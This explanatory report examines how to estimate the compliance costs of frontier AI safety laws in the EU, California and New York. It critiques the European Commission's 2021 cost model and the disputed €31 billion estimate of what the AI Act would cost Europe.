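# Estimating the compliance costs of frontier AI safety obligations

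## What frontier AI safety laws require and what counts as a compliance cost

Frontier AI safety laws require companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess their models for danger, document them, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted such laws since 2024. A compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a legal duty, in staff time, purchases and outside services. Estimates of that cost for frontier AI vary widely, in large part because they differ in which duties and firms they count and in how they treat work that firms would have done without the law.

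### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to prepare certain documents. In the Act, a provider is the company behind a model, and a general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the law as amended to 27 July 2026, lists technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the authorities can ask to see; separate documents for companies that build the model into their own products; a copyright policy; and a public summary of the training content.

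Heavier duties fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a total that engineers call training compute and measure in FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate models below that line, and it has to move the line when technical progress makes this necessary. The extra duties appear on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. Providers must:

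- evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover models that a company never releases to the public.

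These requirements specify few quantities that could be used to estimate costs. "State of the art" and "adequate" don't specify how many tests to run or guards to hire, and a test programme that reflects the state of the art in 2026 may fall short in 2028. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter at the time as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which also costs money.

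Even the Code does not specify how much providers must commit to managing risk. Its Commitment 8 requires them to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk, and to give those people staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the resources only as "appropriate". What is appropriate for a company with thousands of employees could be far too much for a small one. The Code's chairs say on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

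### Duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act share most of their wording. Both apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a new lab with little revenue of its own counts as large if its corporate group exceeds that threshold.

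Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It also has to report critical safety incidents within deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days. A smaller developer's transparency report has to include only the firm's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

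Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must also summarise their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

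The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to provide a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a fee that covers the running costs of the state's new oversight office. California's law protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous internal channel for them.

Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state tells a developer which tests to run. A large developer is legally required to follow its own framework. Its compliance costs therefore depend to a fair degree on what testing it chooses to promise there, which makes the cost of the state laws hard to estimate.

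| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million for the fuller duties | Above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| In force | August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
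| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). On 24 August, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional Article 55 questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Answering such requests also takes staff time, which no one could have estimated from the statute beforehand.

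California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment matters for anyone using older estimates because it introduced the revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also lets the oversight office add reporting requirements by regulation, so a cost estimate based on the current text may be too low.

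The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists both as likely targets of a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, one of which would require approval before release, but none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

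### Kinds of cost

Administrative burden is the cost of producing, keeping and sending the information that a law demands. A substantive cost arises when the firm has to change its product or conduct, for example by running a new test, training a dangerous ability out of a model, or tightening access to its data centres. Article 53 is mostly administrative and Article 55 mostly substantive. The two kinds of cost often arise together. A large developer in New York might need a day to write the summary of a risk assessment and several months to carry out the assessment. An estimate that covers only the summary would measure the administrative burden correctly but may miss most of what the firm spends.

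Some compliance costs are one-off, such as writing the first framework, while others recur, such as reviewing it each year. The first year of a law will therefore cost more than a typical later year, so comparing one estimate's first-year figure with another's annual average can make the two seem to disagree even if they don't.

Direct costs are what the firm itself spends to comply: salaries, computing time, consultants, and charges such as New York's fee. Indirect costs affect the firm or its customers in other ways, such as a launch delayed by testing or higher prices for companies that build on the model. These can be larger than the direct costs, and they are much harder to measure because they don't appear on any invoice. Fines belong in neither group because they are what a firm stands to lose by failing to comply, rather than the price of complying.

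Estimates of compliance costs depend most on whether they count total or incremental cost. Total cost is everything a firm spends on the activities a law requires, while incremental cost is only the part it would not have spent without the law. Suppose a developer already publishes a system card, a long document on a model's abilities and risks, with every release. Under both state laws, a system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required items. The total cost of that duty includes the work of preparing those items, but the incremental cost may be an hour of checking that nothing is missing.

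### The basic calculation

Most estimates come down to a single multiplication, which the analyst repeats for each duty before adding up the results:

**Cost per year = N × (H × W + P) × F × (1 − B)**

N is the number of firms or models the law covers. H is the number of working hours the duty takes each time, W is the hourly wage with overheads, and P is the cost of purchases, such as computing time or outside testers. F is how many times a year the duty arises. B is the business-as-usual factor, the share of the cost that the analyst deducts because firms already do the work. The formula gives the incremental cost when B is at its true value, or the total cost if B is set to zero. Without P and B, it is essentially the Standard Cost Model, which governments use to estimate the cost of paperwork.

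The statutes set some of the frequencies. The summaries on internal use have an F of 4, and New York's disclosure statement has an F of at least one half. The number of transparency reports depends on how many releases the firm chooses to make, and the number of incident reports depends on how many incidents occur. N and F also have to match. If N counts models, F must be a rate per model, or the analyst will count each model twice.

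New York's fee does not fit the formula because the state divides the expenses of its office among the large developers. The total stays the same however many firms the law covers, so each firm pays less when more are covered.

The incremental cost depends heavily on B, the share of the required work that developers would have done anyway. Suppose a law requires ten developers to evaluate every new model, and each developer releases two models a year. Each evaluation takes 2,000 hours at €100 an hour, plus €300,000 for outside testers and computing time, for a total of €500,000. The total cost is 10 × 2 × €500,000, or €10 million a year. If the developers would have done 20% of this work anyway, the incremental cost is €8 million. If they would have done 90% of it, the incremental cost is €1 million. The estimate is most sensitive to B when B is high. Raising B from 90% to 95% halves the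 incremental cost, while raising it from 20% to 25% reduces it by about 6%.

An average can also hide how unevenly costs are spread. Suppose that nine of the ten developers each already do 90% of the required work and a newcomer does none. If the nine spend an extra €100,000 each and the newcomer spends €1 million, the average is €190,000, but the newcomer bears more than half of the €1.9 million total.

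B is important, but there is little evidence on its true value. The California and New York legislatures both wrote into their laws that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that B is high. In the same passages, they added that not all developers disclose enough, which suggests a lower value for at least some firms. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each safety measure in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from leading companies' public documents. This comparison shows which practices have some precedent, but it cannot yield a percentage for B, because a company can mention a practice in public and still do far less of it than the Code calls for.

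Better data on current practice would not determine B, because B is what firms would do without the law, and nobody can observe that. Some companies may have adopted their frameworks because they expected legislation, in which case current practice overstates what they would have done otherwise. Others might have dropped a voluntary practice under competitive pressure if the law did not now prevent it. The cost of that practice becomes incremental once the firm would have dropped it, even though the firm's spending has not risen.

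Overlap between laws raises a similar problem. California and New York require nearly identical frameworks, so a developer that has written one for California needs little new work for New York. Adding separate estimates for the two laws counts the shared expense twice. An analyst can avoid this by counting only what the second law adds, but then the shared expense is attributed entirely to whichever law is priced first.

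### Euros, training cost and revenue

How large a compliance cost looks depends on what it is compared with. In the invented example, each developer spends €1 million a year before any deduction. For a developer that spends €100 million a year on training models and has €5 billion in revenue, that is 1% of training cost but only 0.02% of revenue. For a start-up with €10 million in revenue, it is 10% of revenue, and for one with no revenue yet, the percentage is undefined.

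Each measure suits a different question. Euros show how much money a firm has to find, and are the only unit in which costs can be added up across firms. Revenue indicates ability to pay, which is presumably why both states reserve their fuller duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU's fines work similarly, because 3% of worldwide turnover exceeds the flat €15 million once turnover passes €500 million.

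Dividing compliance cost by training cost compares the price of checking a model with the price of making it, but training cost is also the least stable denominator. Analysts often use the amortised cost of a training run, which counts only the share of the hardware's life that the run used up. Counting the full purchase price of the chips instead sharply lowers the compliance share, even though compliance hasn't changed. A growing training budget has the same effect. If the invented developer's training budget rises from €100 million to €1 billion while its evaluations still cost €1 million, the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

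## The European Commission's cost model for the AI Act

The European Commission published its cost estimate for the AI Act in April 2021, alongside its proposal for the law. The estimate rests on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The study put the cost of compliance at roughly 17% of the cost of developing an AI system. Much of the later debate starts from the study's figures, as does a disputed estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion.

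The cost model estimated compliance costs for "high-risk AI systems", the Act's category for products that could do serious harm, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component that keeps a machine safe. Because the details of the law were still uncertain, the model used the five requirements from the Commission's 2020 White Paper: suitable training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

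### From minutes to euros

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which began in the Netherlands and is now used in almost every EU country. They chose the German version because it includes tables of standard times for the small office tasks needed to meet an obligation, such as checking data, filling in forms or holding a meeting. The times depend on how complex each task is, so they had to judge which level of complexity applied to a "normally efficient" firm.

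For the training data requirement, for example, the cost model includes 1,685 minutes (28 hours) for testing the system in proportion to its risks and 47.5 minutes for disclosing where the data came from. It also adds part of a salary for three of the requirements, and an outside purchase for two of those three.

| Requirement | Working hours | Labour at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
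|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The labour comes to 20,581.5 minutes, or 343 hours, which is about nine weeks of work for one person. At €32 an hour, that costs €10,977. Another €18,300 pays for a fifth of a full-time employee (€12,800 a year), outside security testing (€5,000) and a small purchase (€500). In the model, the total of €29,277 is an annual cost.

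The cost model contains two arithmetic errors, neither of which changes the result much. The times for the nine training-data tasks add up to 480 minutes less than the printed total, a difference of €256. The model also includes 30 hours of outside security work at €200 an hour, which comes to €6,000, but lists the cost as €5,000.

To get from one system to the whole economy, they invented the "AI unit", meaning €170,000 worth of AI system. A system that costs €340,000 to develop counts as two units, and the model assumes that it costs twice as much to bring into compliance. The total then follows from the size of the market:

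**Total cost = (value of the AI market ÷ €170,000) × €29,277**

Renda and colleagues used two commercial forecasts of the world AI market and assumed that the EU would account for 22% of it, which gave an EU market of €31.7 billion to €66.3 billion in 2025. At €170,000 per unit, that is roughly 186,000 to 390,000 units. Applying the five requirements to all of them, at €29,277 each, would cost €5.5 billion to €11.4 billion. Both totals are 17.2% of the market, because €29,277 is 17.2% of €170,000.

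### Deductions for existing practice and for scope

The authors then deducted the cost of work that firms would do anyway. They had no measurements of what AI developers were already doing, so they used an index of how heavily each of 17 sectors relies on data, reasoning that firms experienced in handling data would be better prepared. They assumed that firms in the best-prepared sector, IT, would avoid 50% of the cost, and scaled the savings in other sectors in proportion to their index scores. Transport scored about 11% of IT's value, so its firms would avoid only 5.6%. Across the economy, the deduction for 2020 was about 9%.

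They also assumed that the other sectors would catch up with IT. Preparedness rises by 5% in 2021, 10% in 2022, 50% in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 100% in 2025, with IT's level as the ceiling. By 2025 the average deduction reaches 36.4%, which lowers the compliance cost of a unit from €29,277 to €18,629. The lower figure is 11% of the unit's value.

Most of this 36% deduction isn't business as usual in the ordinary sense, since on the authors' own numbers firms were already doing only about 9% of the work. The authors expected the law to arrive in 2022, and they put the first big jump in preparedness in 2023 for that reason. A firm that gets faster at a task the law makes it do saves money, but it would not have done the task otherwise. In the formula for the basic calculation, learning reduces the hours, H, and leaves the business-as-usual factor, B, unchanged. The €18,629 may still be a fair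 estimate of the cost.

The 50% ceiling is also an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If IT firms could avoid 90% of the cost and everything else stayed the same, the average deduction in 2025 would be about 65%, and a unit would cost roughly €10,100.

Finally, Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and therefore covered by the law, and that these would cost the same to develop as other systems. This reduces the EU total for 2025 to between €347 million and €726 million. They acknowledged that nobody knew the real share, which would depend on how the law defined "high-risk". The total is proportional to this share, so a share of 20% would double it.

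The study's best-known figure, 17%, was calculated before any of these deductions, all of which are included in its best-known totals. Multiplying 17% by the EU's AI market therefore gives a number about 16 times the study's total for 2025.

### Certification and quality management

Besides the cost of meeting a requirement, firms face the cost of proving to an outsider that they have met it. The Commission's cost model assumes that many firms would need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. It estimates the cost of two ways to get one.

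In a type examination, the notified body tests a single product. The firm first writes a technical file, which the authors expected to take 150 hours, a figure taken from laptop certification. At €32 an hour, this costs €4,800. The notified body then spends 49 hours on review, testing and audits, at €300 to €400 an hour, and charges €18,200. The total is €23,000, or 13.5% of the value of a unit. If the product already needs certification under another law, some of the work can serve both certifications, and the extra cost falls to €16,800.

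Alternatively, the notified body can certify the firm's quality management system (its documented procedures for making sure that products meet the requirements) and review the paperwork for each product. The figures for this route come largely from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees that brings one medical device to market. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop considered his numbers the most realistic.

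For a company with no such system, setting one up costs €80,000 to €160,000. With audits, an information security system, staff training and the paperwork for the first product, the one-off bill comes to between €193,000 and €330,000. After that the company pays €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 is the salary of one full-time employee and €9,000 is for annual audits. A company that only has to upgrade an existing system pays €117,750 to €174,800 at the start. (The table in the study prints the headings of these two columns the wrong way round.)

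The one-off compliance cost exceeds the €170,000 cost of developing one AI unit. Most of it is incurred per company, so a company with ten products pays most of it only once. The total therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst applies the cost to every company or to every system.

When Renda and colleagues added certification to their totals, they assumed that every high-risk system would go through type examination. This doubled the upper estimate for the EU in 2025, from €726 million to about €1.5 billion. The assumption is odd because the experts they interviewed had told them that notified bodies rarely if ever examine software in this way. Nobody can test software exhaustively, and the bodies worry about liability if they miss a dangerous defect.

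### How the inputs hold up

The hourly wage of €32 drew the most direct criticism. It was Eurostat's EU-wide average for the information and communication sector, and most of the experts at the workshop thought it too low for people who work on AI. The authors kept it, replying that their critics came from the richer EU economies and that an EU-wide estimate needs an EU-wide average. That reply is reasonable for the average European software firm, but less so for the AI specialists the experts had in mind.

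The wage affects the cost of the part-time staff as well as the 343 hours. Those staff cost €12,800 for a fifth of a year, which implies €64,000 for a full year, or 2,000 hours at €32. About 81% of the €29,277 is therefore proportional to the wage. At €64 an hour, the compliance cost per unit would be about €53,000, or 31% of the unit's value. At €100 an hour, it would be about €79,800, or 47%. The true percentages would probably rise by less, because a firm that pays its compliance staff more is likely to pay its developers more too, so its systems would cost more than €170,000 to build.

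The unit's value is based on little evidence. Renda and colleagues took it from price pages on the websites of companies that sell AI development and related services. They first put the price of a custom system at $100,000 to $300,000 and used the midpoint, $200,000 (about €170,000). On the next page they gave the range as $6,000 to $300,000, citing two of the same websites.

They argued that the unit's exact value was "of secondary importance" because they had asked experts to judge compliance cost as a share of development cost, so the experts would have scaled the compliance cost down for a unit worth €100,000. This argument holds only to the extent that the experts did scale their estimates. The time estimates came from German government tables, in which a meeting takes the same time whether the system under discussion cost €50,000 or €5 million. If the compliance cost stays fixed at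 €29,277, its share of development cost doubles to 34% for a unit worth €85,000 and falls to 12% for one worth €250,000.

The assumption that cost rises in proportion to value has the same weakness, and it matters most for expensive systems. Testing takes more work when a system is more complex, but reading the rules or publishing the provider's contact details doesn't. For small companies, the authors dropped strict proportionality and treated half of the cost of setting up and auditing a quality management system as fixed. On that basis, a company with 50 employees pays €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year, around 80% of what a company twice its size would pay.

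The model also multiplies a yearly cost by the number of units that customers buy in a year. A system that a customer buys outright and uses for five years would need its part-time staff in all five, but the model counts their cost only in the first. This makes the totals too low, although treating first-time tasks, such as getting to know the rules, as annual costs raises them.

The estimate of €29,277 per unit leaves out external lawyers and consultants because spending on them varies so much between firms, even though companies said they would need legal advice for every requirement. The study found rates from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so thirty hours of advice would cost between €7,500 and €48,000, and the upper figure is well above the whole estimate. The study also concentrated on recurring costs and assumed that the industry had already adjusted to the law, because it considered one-off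 costs almost futile to estimate without settled requirements or test procedures. These omissions suggest that the estimate is too low for a firm in its first year, although a firm that already did much of the work would spend less.

### The Commission's lower figures

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) used the study's unit costs but reached a much lower total because it left out two of the five requirements for a typical supplier. It excluded robustness and accuracy (€10,733) because a company has to make sure its product works in any case, and human oversight (€7,764) because the customer who uses the system usually pays for it. These two items make up 63% of the study's total.

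The remaining three come to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. It then deducted about a third for costs that companies would incur anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. The Commission described this as 4–5% of €170,000, although it is closer to 3.5–4%. Applied to an EU market of €65 billion, 4–5% gives about €3 billion for all AI systems. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, so it estimated €100 million to €500 million for those systems.

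| | Supporting study | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements counted | All five | Data, documentation, information |
| Cost per system before deductions | €29,277 | About €10,000 |
| Cost per system in 2025, after business as usual | €18,629 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Share of systems covered | 10% | 5% to 15% |
| EU total for 2025 | €347 million to €726 million | €100 million to €500 million |
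| Outside certification, per system | €16,800 to €23,000 | €3,000 to €7,500 |

The estimate of €100 million to €500 million leaves out human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a system needs it. Leaving it out is fair in an estimate for suppliers, but it means the figure is only part of what the law costs the economy.

Leaving out robustness amounts to setting the business-as-usual factor at 100% for that requirement. The Commission's reason is plausible for ordinary accuracy tests, since few customers would pay for a recruitment tool that doesn't work. It is less convincing for tests that deliberately try to break the system, which a company under commercial pressure might well skip.

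The certification figures differ because the Commission expected most high-risk suppliers to check their own systems. Only safety components and remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, would need an outside assessor. The Commission presumed that the companies behind these already had a quality management system, so its totals exclude the €193,000 to €330,000 cost of setting one up. It expected certification as a whole to cost around €100 million.

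Compliance could cost more than the European Commission estimated, because the estimate leaves out legal fees and uses a wage that most of the consulted experts thought too low. The Commission called the estimate a theoretical maximum because a company that already meets a requirement pays nothing extra for it, but these omitted and understated costs mean it can't be a maximum.

The burden is also heavier for smaller companies. According to the Commission, the average small or medium-sized company adds about €174,000 of value a year, so a compliance cost of €6,000 to €7,000 for one system would equal about 4% of that. For a company with fewer than ten employees, which adds as little as €69,000, the same cost would be 9–10%.

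### Why the figures don't carry over to frontier models

Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users. A company that built AI for other companies would be affected only when its work reached the market inside someone else's product. Articles 53 and 55 of the adopted Act, however, place duties directly on the company behind a general-purpose model, whoever sells the finished product. Legislators added these duties after the Commission had made its proposal, so neither the study nor the impact assessment includes a cost for them, and the impact assessment's section on costs doesn't mention general-purpose models.

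The five requirements overlap only partly with the duties on frontier developers. Record-keeping resembles the technical documentation in Article 53. Robustness, the requirement that the Commission treated as business as usual, includes tests against inputs designed to fool the system, which are a smaller version of the adversarial testing in Article 55. But the study allows €5,000 for outside security testing, while a frontier developer has to use state-of-the-art methods to look for dangerous abilities across a model that can perform thousands of tasks. The study also has no item for reporting serious incidents or for protecting a model from theft.

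The study doesn't support scaling its estimate up to a much more expensive model. Its 17% rate is based on 343 hours of mostly office work, part of a salary and a few purchases for a €170,000 system. A model that costs €100 million to develop would count as 588 AI units, and the same rate would put its annual compliance cost at about €17 million, but the study provides no evidence on whether the proportion holds at that scale.

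The study's method of counting units can also overstate compliance costs for frontier models. It measures the market by customer spending and assumes that developers only just cover their costs, so that spending equals development cost. This assumption might work for custom software, but a frontier developer sells the same model to millions of customers, and each new customer adds to spending without requiring another safety test. If the €100 million model brought in €1 billion, the method would count 5,882 units instead of 588, and the estimated compliance cost would be ten times as high for the same model.

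An analyst can reuse the method of splitting a duty into tasks and estimating the cost of each, but would need new figures for the times, wages and purchases.

### Savings from the 2025 Digital Omnibus

The next official figures, on savings, came after the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives initial estimates of €297.2 million to €433.2 million in possible savings for businesses, national administrations and the public. The figures appear without any indication of whether they are annual or cover a longer period, so they are hard to compare with other estimates. According to the Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, the whole package would save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. If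 the two figures cover the same period, the AI amendments account for 6–9% of the total.

The Commission also estimated that simpler technical documentation would save smaller firms €225 million a year. The 2021 study put the cost of documentation at €4,390 per system, or about €171 million for all the high-risk systems in its higher market forecast for 2025. That total is less than the Commission expected to save by simplifying only some of the work, so the Commission must have assumed more systems or a higher cost for each.

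The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment for the amendments because, it said, they were technical and left no real policy options to compare. Its analysis of the savings, in an accompanying staff paper, builds in many cases on the 2021 impact assessment, so any weakness in the old unit costs may carry over into the new estimates. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Delors Centre think tank, calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that negative effects, such as greater legal uncertainty, could outweigh the savings.

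The criticism of one-sidedness is fair for at least one of the measures. The European Commission proposed to move the supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to its own AI Office. It estimated that the Office's new tasks, including a test environment for new products, would require 53 full-time equivalents, 15 of which could come from existing staff. National authorities would have less to do, but a headline figure for savings doesn't show how much of their work would move to the AI Office.

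Very little of the money concerns frontier models. Most of the measures in the proposal ease the rules for high-risk systems or for smaller companies:

- later deadlines for the high-risk rules, tied to the availability of technical standards;
- simpler documentation and quality management for companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized;
- less registration and more flexible monitoring of products after their sale;
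- no general duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI.

None of these removes a duty to test a general-purpose model, secure it or report incidents. Frontier developers could still benefit slightly. If they also sell products built on their own models, they may deal with the AI Office instead of several national authorities. The proposal would also let developers of any model process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to find and correct bias.

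According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), several large businesses and associations, especially from outside Europe, wanted the Commission to revise the threshold above which a model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission's list of measures doesn't include that change. The revision could have saved a developer much more than simpler forms, because a model below the threshold is exempt from all of Article 55 unless the Commission designates it individually.

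The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Companies had no high-risk duties to comply with in 2025, so nobody can yet compare the 2021 forecasts for that year with what companies actually spend. The European Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029.

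## The dispute over the €31 billion estimate

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, a think tank used the Commission's supporting study to argue that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The study's own estimates for the same years add up to between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion. Both figures draw on the same tables, and most of the gap comes from whether the cost of compliance is applied to every AI system in Europe or only to the high-risk ones.

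The €31 billion estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* also predicted that the AI Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and the cost to a small firm at up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

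### Rebuilding the number

Renda and colleagues published a table of what it would cost to apply all five of their requirements to every AI system in the EU, with no deduction for existing practice. With the higher of their two market forecasts, the yearly totals for 2021 to 2025, in millions of euros, are:

**2,661 + 3,829 + 5,510 + 7,929 + 11,410 = 31,339**

CEPS, the think tank that led the study, guessed that Mueller had instead multiplied the study's 17% compliance rate by all AI investment in those years. That investment comes to €182 billion, and 17% of it is €30.9 billion. The two methods are the same calculation, because each yearly total is 17.2% of that year's market.

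The table below shows how the five-year total changes with the share of AI systems the law covers. The Commission expected a share of 5% to 15%, the study assumed 10%, and Mueller later defended his estimate by arguing that up to 35% of the economy was exposed.

| Share of AI systems covered | Higher forecast, no deduction | Higher forecast, with deduction | Lower forecast, with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
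| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion | €1.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion | €0.5 billion |

Reducing coverage from 100% to 10% divides the total by ten. The deduction for existing practice starts at about 9% and doesn't reach 36% until 2025, so it divides the total by only 1.3. Together, the two changes reduce €31.3 billion to €2.4 billion, a factor of 13. Using the lower market forecast divides the result by another 2.3, but Mueller's choice of the higher forecast was reasonable, since Renda and colleagues also considered it more likely.

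The sum also includes €2.7 billion for 2021, which should be left out because the study assumed that the Act would take effect in 2022. Without it, the total for full coverage is €28.7 billion.

Mueller's figure of €10.9 billion a year is harder to trace, because the study's table gives €11.4 billion for 2025. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported the €10.9 billion as investment that Europe would lose, rather than as a compliance cost. The figure is about 16% of the AI market that the study forecast for 2025, so the compliance cost and the "almost 20%" fall in investment may be the same estimate.

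A fall of that size would require the 17% charge to apply to nearly all AI systems. If every system cost 17% more, a firm with a fixed budget could buy about 15% fewer of them. If only one system in ten cost more, the fall across all AI would be about 1.5%. Firms could react more strongly than a fixed budget implies, for example by giving up on AI altogether. But ITIF's introduction to the report lists deterred investment in European AI start-ups among the "unquantifiable" costs that the analysis excludes, which is hard to reconcile with a headline that gives a percentage for lost investment.

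### CEPS's objections

In September 2021, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* accused the Center of misleadingly recompiling the study's numbers. It objected that the main compliance costs fall only on high-risk systems, that many companies already do part of what the law requires, and that the Center had treated whole sectors of the economy as high-risk.

The objection about coverage refutes the €31 billion estimate. The Commission's proposal did not impose the five requirements on all AI, and Mueller's own report describes them as duties for high-risk systems. Even at his later figure of 35% coverage, the total would be €11 billion, about a third of the estimate.

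The 10% share was only an assumption, and CEPS conceded in the rebuttal that researchers could challenge it. CEPS also pointed out that 10% falls within the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, but this is weak support because the Commission relied on the study for much of its cost analysis.

The objection about existing practice is right in principle but matters much less, because the deduction removes only 23% of the five-year total. With the 10% share but no deduction, the estimate would be €3.1 billion.

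CEPS's objection about whole sectors answered a separate claim in Mueller's report, that sectors worth €3.4 trillion, including education, health, finance and IT, count as high-risk. The draft law listed particular uses within such areas. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not all software a school might buy. CEPS was therefore right that 35% is a poor estimate of the share covered. Counting by sector can also miss systems, because the draft covered AI used in recruitment, and companies in every sector recruit.

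### The Center's defence

In his reply to Tech Monitor, Mueller called the Commission's 10% figure arbitrary. He expected the true share to grow because the draft used vague terms and let regulators add to the list of high-risk uses. In *More Than Meets The AI* (December 2021), Barczentewicz and Mueller extended the argument to the definition of AI. The draft counted software as AI if its developers had used any of a long list of techniques, including logic-based and statistical methods. They argued that under this wording, a school would be operating a high-risk AI system if it used a simple spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants lived in its catchment area.

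The example fits the wording of the draft quite well, because the macro helps decide who gets a school place. Another of their examples is a tool that helps a bank's customer service staff find case files. They call it high-risk because it relates to financial services, but this seems doubtful, since the use they list from the draft is access to services, such as credit scoring.

Even a broad definition of AI would not justify the €31 billion estimate, because the study's forecasts covered EU spending on AI, not on ordinary software such as spreadsheets. If the law also covered ordinary software, an analyst would have to add that software to the market and estimate its compliance cost separately. Applying the full rate to AI systems that are not high-risk does neither. The study's formula also scales compliance cost with development cost, so it would assign very little to a spreadsheet macro.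 That is probably too low for a school that has to work through the whole list of duties. The Center had therefore found a real gap in the study, but its own estimate doesn't fill it.

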